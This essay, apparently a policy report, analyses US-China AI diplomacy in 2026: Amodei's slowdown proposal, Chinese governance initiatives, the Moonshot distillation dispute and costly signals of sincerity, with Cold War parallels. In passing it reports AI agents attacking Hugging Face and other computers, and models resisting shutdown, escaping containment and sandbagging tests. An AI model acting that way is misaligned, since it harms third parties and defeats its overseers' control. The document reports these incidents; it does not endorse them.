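By the time of the Geneva talks, Beijing had also seen an earlier American worry about AI lead to restrictions on China, if The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is right. According to the article, early concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general turned into concern about China in particular in 2021 and 2022. Washington then made slowing China's progress a policy goal, which it pursued through sweeping export controls in October 2022.

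Even a Chinese government convinced of the danger might refuse Amodei's terms. Suppose a joint slowdown would spare China 5 units of expected damage, as in the earlier example of joint restraint, and China would give up 2 units by holding back. It would accept, because it would be 3 units better off. But if the terms also required it to accept chip controls that took away another 6 units, it would end up 3 units worse off and refuse.

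But the export controls already exist, and Washington may keep them whatever China does. If it does, China loses 6 by refusing and only 3 by accepting, so it should accept despite its resentment. Refusing makes sense mainly as a way to bargain. Suppose a refusal would eventually lead either to a joint slowdown without controls, a gain of 3 for China, or to no change, which leaves it with the loss of 6. China should then hold out if it thinks the better outcome has more than a one in three chance. That would give even a government worried about AI a reason to turn the conversation to export controls, as the Chinese delegates did in Geneva.

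Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. The threat would give China more to lose by refusing, but if Beijing already suspects a trap, it could also take the threat as confirmation.

### Replies to the suspicion

A state's failure to restrain itself first is weak evidence that it isn't afraid. If acting alone would remove only part of the risk and give its rival the lead, a frightened government may still wait for the other side. Amodei told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. The excuse is less convincing for a country with a long lead, which could slow down for a few months and still be ahead. Some American companies paused parts of their work in 2026, although their government had not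 asked them to.

Americans can also support chip controls for reasons unrelated to the risk of AI escaping human control. In its May article, Anthropic cites censorship, the repression of minorities and the Chinese military's use of AI.

Support for chip controls is only weak evidence that an American safety appeal is a ploy if many sincere people also support them. Suppose a Chinese analyst initially thinks an appeal is as likely to be a ploy as to be sincere. If 60 percent of sincere speakers and 95 percent of insincere ones would back the controls, learning that the speaker backs them should raise the analyst's estimate that the appeal is a ploy from 50 percent to only 61 percent. A wish to widen the American lead is stronger evidence if fewer sincere speakers share it. If 30 percent of sincere speakers and 90 percent of insincere ones have that wish, learning that the speaker has it should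 raise the estimate from 50 to 75 percent.

Amodei openly stated his wish to preserve the American lead, which suggests that his proposal was not a trap for Beijing. He seems to have been writing mainly for Americans, who were likely to ask whether a slowdown would let China overtake them. He assured them that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". That assurance made his proposal easier for Washington to accept but harder for Beijing.

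Amodei's timing also has an innocent explanation. He wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful systems might go wrong, and compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. Washington, too, had raised the danger before its lead appeared narrow, at the Geneva talks eight months before DeepSeek's R1 showed how close Chinese companies had come.

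Anthropic defends the American lead over China as a safety measure. If the two countries were evenly matched, it argues, companies would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. The company also thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large advantage.

To show what a Chinese lead might mean, the May article reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Those results are a good reason to worry about misuse, but they show much less about which country's developers would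 keep control of a far more capable system, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

A writer in Lawfare drew the opposite conclusion in 2025, arguing that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest for a powerful military technology is. If both countries get transformative AI at about the same time, neither has to fear a sudden change in the balance of power. Both arguments could be partly right, since a close race may make a truce more valuable but also make companies less careful until one is signed. Beijing can't be expected to accept Anthropic's argument, because anyone who trusted China more could use the same reasoning to favor a large Chinese lead.

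The best reply to the Commerce Ministry is that Amodei doesn't speak for the American government, which rejected the slowdown he proposed. Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to KPBS. If Washington had been behind the appeal, the president probably wouldn't have attacked it two days after it appeared.

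Beijing could argue that Washington rejected the part of Amodei's essay that would have restrained American companies but kept much of the part that restrained Chinese ones. Washington did keep controls on the most advanced chips, but Trump was softer on China than Amodei was. NDTV reports that he was open to selling China H200 chips and had held back from harsher measures against smuggling and distillation. Officials in Beijing could fairly conclude that Washington wanted to stay ahead, but they had little basis for thinking it was using talk of danger to do so.

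### What Chinese experts think

Several prominent Chinese experts take the danger seriously and have sought to work with foreigners on it. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction. Andrew Yao has signed warnings with Western scientists. At a discussion in Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, regretted that bad relations between China and the United States were hindering efforts to manage AI's risks. Her complaint doesn't imply that American scientists are lying about the danger.

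The Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted three researchers who disapproved of Amodei's essay. Because the newspaper chose whom to quote, their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese experts in general think, but their objections differ. Xiang was the most hostile and called the proposal groundless. Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's, as Stan reports.

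Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, focused more on technology companies' incentives. He said they have strong short-term reasons to portray AI as more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is, and that a company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its product will determine national security. His criticism would apply equally to a Chinese company, and it is the only one of the three researchers' objections that gives a reason to doubt the size of the danger.

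Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote more personally about the race. His blog post, published on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, soon went viral, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and he expected AI to match him at this within a year. He kept working on the systems that would replace him because other companies would build them anyway. He wrote that when everyone was so fixated on destroying themselves, he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race".

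Much of this resembles what American researchers who worry about AI say, but Liu feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and he especially didn't want Anthropic to control it. His remedy was to give everyone the most advanced AI, openly and cheaply. Anthropic's May article treats open release as a danger in itself, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

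## How Washington reads Chinese calls for AI cooperation

Beijing's proposals for AI cooperation mix safety with self-interest, much as Amodei's essay did. China asks for safer AI and, often in the same document, for an end to restrictions that hold back its companies. American sceptics tend to conclude that China's real aim is to get the restrictions lifted.

### What China has proposed

China set out its main proposal in October 2023, a year after Washington imposed sweeping chip controls. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) contains eleven recommendations, several about safety. The ministry wants governments to test AI systems according to their risk and to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing them. It also wants developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and major powers to be prudent about military AI.

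The ministry also recommends that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a phrase that plainly covers American export controls. It wants developing countries to have more say, and supports United Nations discussions about an international institution to govern AI.

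The ministry never asks any country to develop AI more slowly or to limit how capable it becomes. Its request that AI be available to the public on open-source terms is in tension with safety, because terrorists can download an open model too. At China's main AI forum in July 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that nobody can reverse a decision to share such a model, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. He suggested sharing only models below an agreed risk threshold.

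Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. He warned that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies, and complained that chips were in short supply. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but Xinhua mentions no specific limit on frontier AI.

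Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the organisation's founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South's call. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended and called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

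Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, spoke more directly about safety before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. AI Safety in China quotes him as calling for a "race to the top" on safety and urging both countries to "check brakes before setting off". His remark left open how fast the countries should develop AI, since checking the brakes doesn't require driving more slowly.

Chinese experts were more specific at the time of that visit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and suggested joint exercises for AI emergencies and technical exchanges on testing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules that Washington alone had defined. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian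 AI and open-source models. Neither speaks for the government, but both offered cooperation on safety while rejecting the kind of controls Washington already had.

### The case for suspicion

An American official could accept the Initiative's safety passages fairly easily, but accepting the whole text would mean agreeing that Washington's export controls are illegitimate. China repeated its demand for access at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, stressing "equitable rights to AI development", according to *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025). A suspicious American would see China's safety appeals as the respectable part of a campaign to get chips.

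But China's demand for equal treatment has a less calculating explanation. Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* traces their wariness to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers obtained from China in the nineteenth century. Officials who fear that a safety deal could lock China into second place would insist on equal rights even if they were sincerely worried about AI.

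The proposals also help Beijing win over developing countries. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* describes China's 2025 action plan on AI governance as a challenge that forces Washington either to take part or to look obstructionist. Dulles had hoped for a similar effect in 1958, when he expected Moscow to veto his proposal for an Arctic inspection zone. If governments that join China's organisation also adopt Chinese companies' models, Beijing gains customers as well as votes. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that if Washington fails to promote American technology abroad, China, rather than the United States, will almost certainly build the foundations of an AI-filled world.

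Sceptics can also object that an agreement would restrain an open society more than a closed one. Suppose both countries promise to limit the training of new models, and a country that secretly breaks the promise gains 5 units but loses 10 if others find out. In the United States, employees, journalists and courts might expose a violation 80 percent of the time, so cheating would leave the country 3 units worse off on average. If outsiders would discover a Chinese violation only 20 percent of the time, cheating would leave China 3 units better off on average. The promise would then restrain only the Americans, unless inspectors could raise the chance of discovery in China above 50 percent.

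This is a good argument for inspection in a future treaty, but a weak one against China's existing proposals, which contain no such limit to break. The difference in openness matters most if Beijing wants to cheat, because a closed society can also restrain its companies more easily when its leaders want to. Chinese developers must already pass government reviews of safety and content before releasing a model, whereas American developers submit models to the government's testing centre voluntarily, according to CTV News.

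American diplomats also doubt that Beijing would keep talking in a crisis. They complain that China has long manipulated dialogue for political gain, and point out that it ended climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, had visited Taiwan. If either side closes an emergency channel whenever relations turn bad, the channel is unlikely to be open in a crisis, when it is needed.

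*MAD problem* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in April 2026, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." Someone who believes that will judge any Chinese proposal mainly by whether it helps China catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. According to VOA, he said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could bear, but he thought talks could help both governments understand the risks.

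### The Moonshot dispute

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, which anyone could download and modify. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, it was one of the largest models from any Chinese developer. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. The administration also accused the company of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad.

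Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot used Fable's output to train Kimi K3. AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left Moonshot enough time to do so. Even if the accusation was true, Moonshot would have trained on the American model's answers, not copied the model itself.

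Bessent then warned of possible sanctions, and the Commerce Department investigated whether Chinese companies were getting American chips illegally. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Reuters that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" both the AI talks planned for September and that month's meeting between Trump and Xi. Beijing was considering whether to stop people overseas from using Chinese models.

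Washington had been more careful a month earlier. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a government panel had approved adding those companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Diplomacy had already affected how hard Washington pressed Chinese companies, which gives Beijing a practical reason to keep talks going whatever it thinks about AI.

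The AI talks went ahead despite the Moonshot dispute. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In May, Bessent had said that talks could start within four to eight weeks, which meant mid-July at the latest. Kratsios made his accusation after that date, so it can't have caused the first delay, but it may have narrowed what the two sides were willing to discuss.

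Holding the dialogue inside the trade consultations made it easier to arrange but put AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs and export controls. Either government could offer a concession on safety in return for something unrelated, or withhold cooperation on safety as punishment. Americans who suspect that Beijing uses safety to bargain for chips will be uncomfortable with this arrangement, although Washington agreed to it.

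On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Exame reported in *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026) that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal to rent computing power in Indonesia, though the company did not confirm it. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

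Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety at their meeting. China's public account of the conversation did not mention chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If Beijing discussed safety only to win relief from export controls, the meeting would have been an obvious time to demand it or break off the discussion. This is only modest evidence that Beijing has other reasons, because governments edit such accounts and Xi also wanted to protect a thaw in trade relations.

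### What would be odd for a mere ploy

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* collects evidence for a more trusting reading. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, chose statements that support coordination, so the collection can't show how common such views are in China. But some of the statements go well beyond diplomatic politeness. In July 2026 Xi called for China and other countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

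In September 2026 TC260, the Chinese standards committee, wrote that AI was trending towards self-improvement and might move too fast for humans to control. It also discussed reports of models resisting shutdown, escaping containment and deliberately doing badly on tests. The table shows what China gives up by taking such steps, and whether they would make sense even if Chinese leaders did not fear losing control of AI.

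| Chinese action | Cost to China | Would it make sense without that fear? |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and proposals for global governance | Very little | Yes, they win support abroad |
| Government reviews before release | Time and money for developers | Largely, because the Party wants to control content |
| CnAISDA, the AI safety association | Little, since it does no testing itself | Largely, because it gives China a voice in international discussions |
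| TC260's warnings about shutdown and deception | Little, since its framework is voluntary | Less so, because censorship doesn't require them |
| Scientists' warnings of extinction | Perhaps some risk to their careers | They show what the scientists fear, but not what leaders fear |

The reviews are the most burdensome item, but they are weak evidence that Chinese leaders fear runaway AI, because the Party would want them anyway. TC260's warnings are less burdensome but better evidence. Suppose an observer starts with a 50 percent estimate that Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously. If TC260 would publish such warnings 80 percent of the time under worried leaders and 40 percent of the time under unworried ones, seeing them should raise that estimate to 67 percent. The reviews would barely raise it if both kinds of leader would almost certainly require them.

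TC260's warnings add less to the evidence that AI is dangerous than independent findings would. Much of the best-known evidence of misbehaving models came from American companies, and the Chinese committee does not confirm it by repeating it. Western officials had the same reason to discount Soviet work on nuclear winter. But the Soviet campaign addressed foreigners, while TC260 writes guidance for Chinese developers, who would gain nothing from warnings meant to scare Washington.

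China would lose much more by limiting open-weight releases. Chinese models account for about 60 percent of American companies' use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, although most companies may buy their AI elsewhere. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, told Reuters it was plausible that Beijing would reconsider open releases of frontier models, "but the bar for doing so is high". If Beijing did limit them, Washington would still have to work out why, because Beijing has considered cutting off foreign users in retaliation for sanctions.

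Weak safety work does not necessarily mean that a developer is indifferent to safety. Industry observers told Reuters that many Chinese developers lack the computing power for extensive safety training and use what they have to improve their models. Export controls contribute to that shortage. Still, a developer that gives all its scarce computing power to capability has made a choice, and a foreign government has reason to worry about the result whether the cause is indifference or a lack of computing power.

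An American negotiator could accept that Chinese leaders both fear AI and want chips, and could agree to exchange incident reports while keeping the chip controls. Washington did roughly this in the autumn of 2026.

### "China will not slow down"

In American politics, suspicion of China affects domestic rules as well as diplomacy. The usual argument is that China will not slow down, so the United States will lose the AI race if it restrains its companies. On 8 September 2026, Bessent used this argument against a pause. Trump also said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He made clear that he did not want to share the country's technological lead with China, according to VOA, even as he agreed with Xi to continue talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

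By November, Trump still had not accepted international limits on AI. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he had repeatedly rejected far-reaching global governance of AI, warning that it could hold the United States back in competition with China.

The argument is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone and much weaker against safety tests. In the earlier example, an 8-month American lead disappeared in two years when American companies worked a third more slowly. If the government instead held each finished model for a month of testing while the companies worked on the next one at normal speed, their lead in released models would fall to 7 months and stay there. Testing could reduce the lead further if it forced developers to retrain models or stopped them from using new models in their own research.

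Chinese companies already face mandatory reviews before release, so competition with them is a poor reason to reject all such reviews in the United States. The Chinese reviews are partly about political content, and the rules don't cover changes users make to a model after release. An American law could focus on dangerous capabilities instead.

During the Moonshot dispute, White House AI adviser David Sacks used the race with China to argue against regulation. He wrote that the United States would keep winning if it did not hobble itself with "unnecessary rules", according to CTV News. But he also dismissed alarm about China's latest model, saying that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop", and accused leading American developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

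According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied against cheaper Chinese models, arguing that these could undermine their businesses. Dean Ball, OpenAI's lead strategist, wrote that the administration could "create large amounts of regulatory risk" around the use of Chinese open-weight models. Such a policy would restrict competitors without slowing American developers. That commercial benefit is a reason to ask for evidence, which Kratsios did not provide in the Moonshot case.

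The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* blames talk of an AI race for making cooperation with China "anathema" to many people in American industry and government. The group, which campaigns on science policy, also argues that technology leaders backed Trump in return for freedom from regulation. If so, some of them would oppose restraint even without a Chinese rival. A believable Chinese promise to slow down would take away their best argument, but they would still oppose restraint.

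American sceptics can also interpret either a Chinese refusal or a Chinese offer to talk about safety as confirming their suspicion. They can say that a refusal shows China will not slow down and that an offer shows it wants chips. Dulles handled Soviet offers in a similar way. To test this suspicion, Washington would have to say in advance what Chinese conduct would count against it, such as accepting inspectors or limiting open releases without getting chips in return.

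### China's pace and intentions

China has shown no sign of slowing down on its own. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October 2026, three months after Kimi K3, and charged a third less for it. In the American government's tests, however, the best Chinese models were still roughly eight months behind in the spring. Chinese developers also have less computing power, so their pace reflects American controls as well as their own choices. Trump told Fox News in November that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

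Beijing's aims are harder to establish than its pace. Atlantic Council's *It’s time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* says that the Chinese government sees AI as a driver of "comprehensive national power" and wants to integrate it quickly into factories, consumer products, surveillance and the armed forces. China can pursue this competitive plan without its companies being first to build a system far beyond human ability. A government with these priorities might accept a limit on the most advanced models if it could keep using existing ones, or it might equally refuse because better models would also improve its factories and weapons.

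Sceptics in Washington have good reason to say that China is not slowing its AI development unilaterally. They know much less about whether it would accept a joint limit with inspections. None of the Chinese proposals offers one, and Trump has rejected international controls, so neither government has had to show whether it would accept such a limit.

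## What has made a rival's warning believable

A government that wants a rival to believe its warning can do something a bluffer would avoid. Political scientists call this a costly signal, and Andrew Kydd explains how such signals work in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. For Kydd, a state trusts its rival if it believes the rival would rather cooperate than exploit the state's cooperation. Promises do little to build this trust, because an exploiter can make them too.

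Suppose a listener thinks a rival is as likely to be sincere as insincere. Suppose also that a sincere rival would make a certain gesture 80 percent of the time, and an insincere one 10 percent of the time. Out of 100 sincere and 100 insincere rivals, 80 sincere ones and 10 insincere ones would make the gesture. A listener who sees it should therefore put the chance that the rival is sincere at 80 in 90, or about 89 percent.

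An insincere rival holds back from a large safety gesture because it would lose more than a sincere rival would. Suppose any rival that halts missile production for a year loses 4 units of relative position. A sincere rival thinks the halt also reduces the danger, which is worth 3 units to it, so it loses only 1 overall. An insincere rival that sees no danger loses all 4. If being believed is worth 3 units to either, only the sincere rival gains by halting. If the halt were small enough to lose less than 3 units of position, an insincere rival would gain from it too.

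| Size of the halt | Net loss to a sincere rival | Net loss to an insincere rival | Who would make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.5 | 2 | Both |
| As described | 1 | 4 | Only the sincere rival |
| Four times as large | 4 | 16 | Neither |

A small gesture convinces nobody because a bluffer would make it too, but a state that is already behind may be unable to risk a large one, even if its warning is honest.

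Even a perfect signal of sincerity shows only what a rival believes, and the rival may be wrong. In the earlier Bayesian example, a warning from a rival of doubtful sincerity raised the listener's estimate of the danger from 20 to 30 percent. If the rival had first made a gesture that raised the listener's confidence in its sincerity to 89 percent, the same warning would have raised the estimate to 53 percent. Certainty of the rival's sincerity would have raised it to only 69 percent.

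A sacrifice also does little to reveal whether a rival that fears the danger is seeking an advantage too. A rival with both motives gets the same 3 units of safety from the halt as an honest one, so it can make the sacrifice just as easily. The sacrifice is therefore better evidence of the rival's fear than of its goodwill.

### Holding back first

Kydd's main example of a rival winning trust is the end of the Cold War. Western governments doubted Gorbachev's early speeches, but by the end of 1988 he had done several things that an expansionist leader would have avoided. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy about 1,850 missiles to America's 850 and let American inspectors onto its bases. In December 1988 Gorbachev promised to cut 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw 5,000 tanks from East Germany,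 Czechoslovakia and Hungary, where a leader planning a surprise attack on Western Europe would have wanted to keep them.

Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing had made much less impression on Washington. The Soviet Union stopped testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join it. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, and it lasted until February 1987, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. Reagan's officials dismissed the halt as propaganda. They said Moscow had just finished a burst of tests, as it had before its halt of 1958, and that nobody could verify a test ban properly. Reagan invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American explosion, which would have improved monitoring without stopping any tests.

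The complaint about timing was reasonable in August 1985 but weakened with each extension. A government that has just finished a test series loses little by stopping for five months. But the Soviet Union had carried out more than 20 tests in 1984, so by early 1987 it had probably given up about 30 tests. If a sincere government would renew such a halt 90 percent of the time and an insincere one half the time, three renewals should raise a listener's confidence that the government is sincere from 50 to 85 percent.

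Reagan would probably have gone on testing even if he had been that confident. His administration held that as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons, it needed tests to check existing warheads and develop new ones. The Soviet halt did not lower what Washington thought it would give up by stopping, which is c in the acceptance condition. The halt had more effect on Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests for a year if the Soviet Union also limited its testing, but House leaders dropped the measure in October as Reagan prepared to meet Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

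Matthew Evangelista describes a similar obstacle in his 1990 article *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of what Western governments had been proposing on disarmament, including limits on the size of armies and international control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields. The French delegate said it looked too good to be true. The United States did not build on the concessions, and in September it placed a reservation on all its earlier proposals. Evangelista argues that mistrust alone can't explain this. American leaders wanted to rearm West Germany and keep their nuclear advantage, so they no longer much wanted the agreement they had been proposing.

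Another Soviet concession that week was more successful. On 15 May the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to withdraw its troops from Austria, which helped bring about a summit in Geneva in July. Two years earlier, Eisenhower had named an Austrian treaty as one of the deeds that would show Soviet good faith, so dismissing it once Moscow signed would have been awkward.

In 2026 the self-restraint came from American AI companies. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation involving tool use for its most capable models, and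 would resume training only when confident that it had added enough safeguards.

These pauses were weak signals to Beijing. They followed incidents in which the companies' own systems had broken into other people's computers, so even a company that thought talk of runaway AI was nonsense had reason to stop, if only to avoid lawsuits. If a sincere company would pause 95 percent of the time after such an incident and an insincere one 70 percent, an observer who thought sincerity 50 percent likely should raise that estimate to only 58 percent after seeing a pause. The companies also lost little, since two weeks is about a sixteenth of an eight-month lead. And Chinese officials could not check that the training had stopped.

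There is little sign that Beijing treated the pauses as evidence. On 14 September, after both companies had announced their August pauses, the Chinese foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering". Two weeks later, when OpenAI's wider pause was already public, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, citing good relations and "AI for good and for all". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), which reports his remarks, does not mention the pauses.

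### Evidence that both sides can check

Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958, as the Conference of Experts, to work out whether anyone could test nuclear weapons in secret. They left governments to decide whether to stop testing. In seven weeks the scientists agreed on a network of about 170 ground stations and 10 ships, which would pick up sound waves, earth tremors and radio pulses and collect radioactive debris. They expected it to detect explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing.

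But the experts had relied heavily on data from a single underground explosion. When the United States set off more that October, the tremors were weaker than expected, which meant the network would mistake many more earthquakes for explosions. American negotiators presented the new findings in January 1959. Their Soviet counterparts refused to reopen the question because they suspected Washington was looking for a way out of a test ban. The findings were sound, but they came from American data alone and helped the Americans who opposed a ban.

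In 1986 American scientists got round this problem by putting seismic instruments on Soviet soil. In May the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Yevgeniy Velikhov, the physicist behind the Soviet nuclear-winter programme, was the agreement's main Soviet backer. By July American seismologists were running a station at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site, and they later added two more. They found that the region's hard rock carried high-frequency tremors very well, so the instruments could detect smaller explosions than many American officials had assumed.

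During the Soviet moratorium, the stations let Americans check whether the Soviet Union was testing. This answered much of Washington's complaint about verification, but Washington still wanted to keep testing. When Soviet tests resumed in 1987, however, the Soviet authorities made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions. The two governments later measured each other's tests in Kazakhstan and Nevada in 1988, and in 1990 they ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The private project probably helped by showing that Moscow would let foreign instruments in, though improving relations mattered too.

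Seismometers could settle whether a country had tested a bomb, but no comparable instrument could have settled the dispute over nuclear winter.

Joint scientific statements on AI provide some common ground but no measurements. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, set out "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. The Singapore Consensus, which researchers from China, the United States and other countries first drew up in 2025, lists safety research that could benefit even competitors. It covers ways to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them once they are in use. The list shows that scientists in China and the United States think the same problems deserve study, but neither government can use it to work out how likely a catastrophe is.

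Experiments that both countries can repeat would be harder to dismiss. An American laboratory can download a Chinese open-weight model, test whether it tries to avoid being shut down, and publish the method so that a Chinese laboratory can run the same test on the same model. Neither has to trust the other's report. But the most capable American models, which are the most likely to show new dangers first, are closed. Beijing has to take American companies' word for what happens inside them, much as Soviet negotiators would have had to trust American seismic data in 1959.

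### Sharing safety technology

A government can also show that it takes a danger seriously by helping its rival avoid an accident. The rival doesn't have to slow down, so it has less reason to suspect a trap. The government gains from helping only if an accident in the rival's country would hurt it too. Suppose such an accident would do the government 100 units of harm, and a safety device would lower the chance of one from 5 to 3 percent. Sharing the device is then worth 2 units to the government. But if the device also lets the rival put its weapons into service sooner, and this weakens the government's relative position by 3 units, the government will keep the device to itself.

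In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding examines when the United States has shared nuclear safety technology. He finds that much depends on how complicated the technology is. A state can share a simple idea in a conversation or a speech, but sharing a complicated system often requires scientists to work together for years, which is difficult without trust and brings them closer to each other's secrets.

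In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described American safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear it. Soviet engineers could design locks for their own weapons from the general principle, without seeing an American warhead. The Soviet Union developed such locks, but it is uncertain how much they owed to American hints.

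Cooperation with Russia went much further after the Soviet collapse. American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories from 1992, and the United States supplied strengthened containers, armoured blankets and improved railway cars for moving warheads. Russia could use this equipment without revealing how its warheads worked. Years of contact between the scientists then made more sensitive projects possible, until relations between the governments broke down again.

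Nuclear security cooperation between the United States and China failed. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration decided against sharing warhead locks with China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. Scientists from the two countries cooperated for a few years on guarding nuclear material, but that contact collapsed in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

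The recipient may also distrust the technology it is offered. Pakistani officials worried that American locks for their nuclear weapons might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable the weapons. China raised a similar worry about AI hardware in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it was selling there contained back doors.

From 1983 Reagan said that the United States might share its missile defences with the Soviet Union once it had developed them, so that both countries could safely give up nuclear missiles. When he repeated the offer at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take it seriously because the Americans wouldn't even share dairy equipment.

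Reagan probably meant his promise to share missile defences, but it required nothing of him at the time, and a later president could have broken it. The United States would also have had its defences before it had to share anything, and in the years between, the Soviet Union would have faced exactly the danger it feared. Immediately sharing something smaller, such as data from early experiments, would have been better evidence of his sincerity.

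Treasury Secretary Bessent's plan for the two countries to compare how they test AI models before release would be a modest form of shared safety technology. A written test procedure is close to the simple end of Ding's range, because it can help a developer find a dangerous ability without explaining how to build a better model. Checking a model for hidden goals is further towards the complicated end, since researchers may need access to its inner workings. Some safety methods also make models more useful. If a Chinese company learned to make its software agents obey instructions more reliably, it could sell them for more jobs, and the American lead would shrink a little.

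### Agreements that need little shared belief

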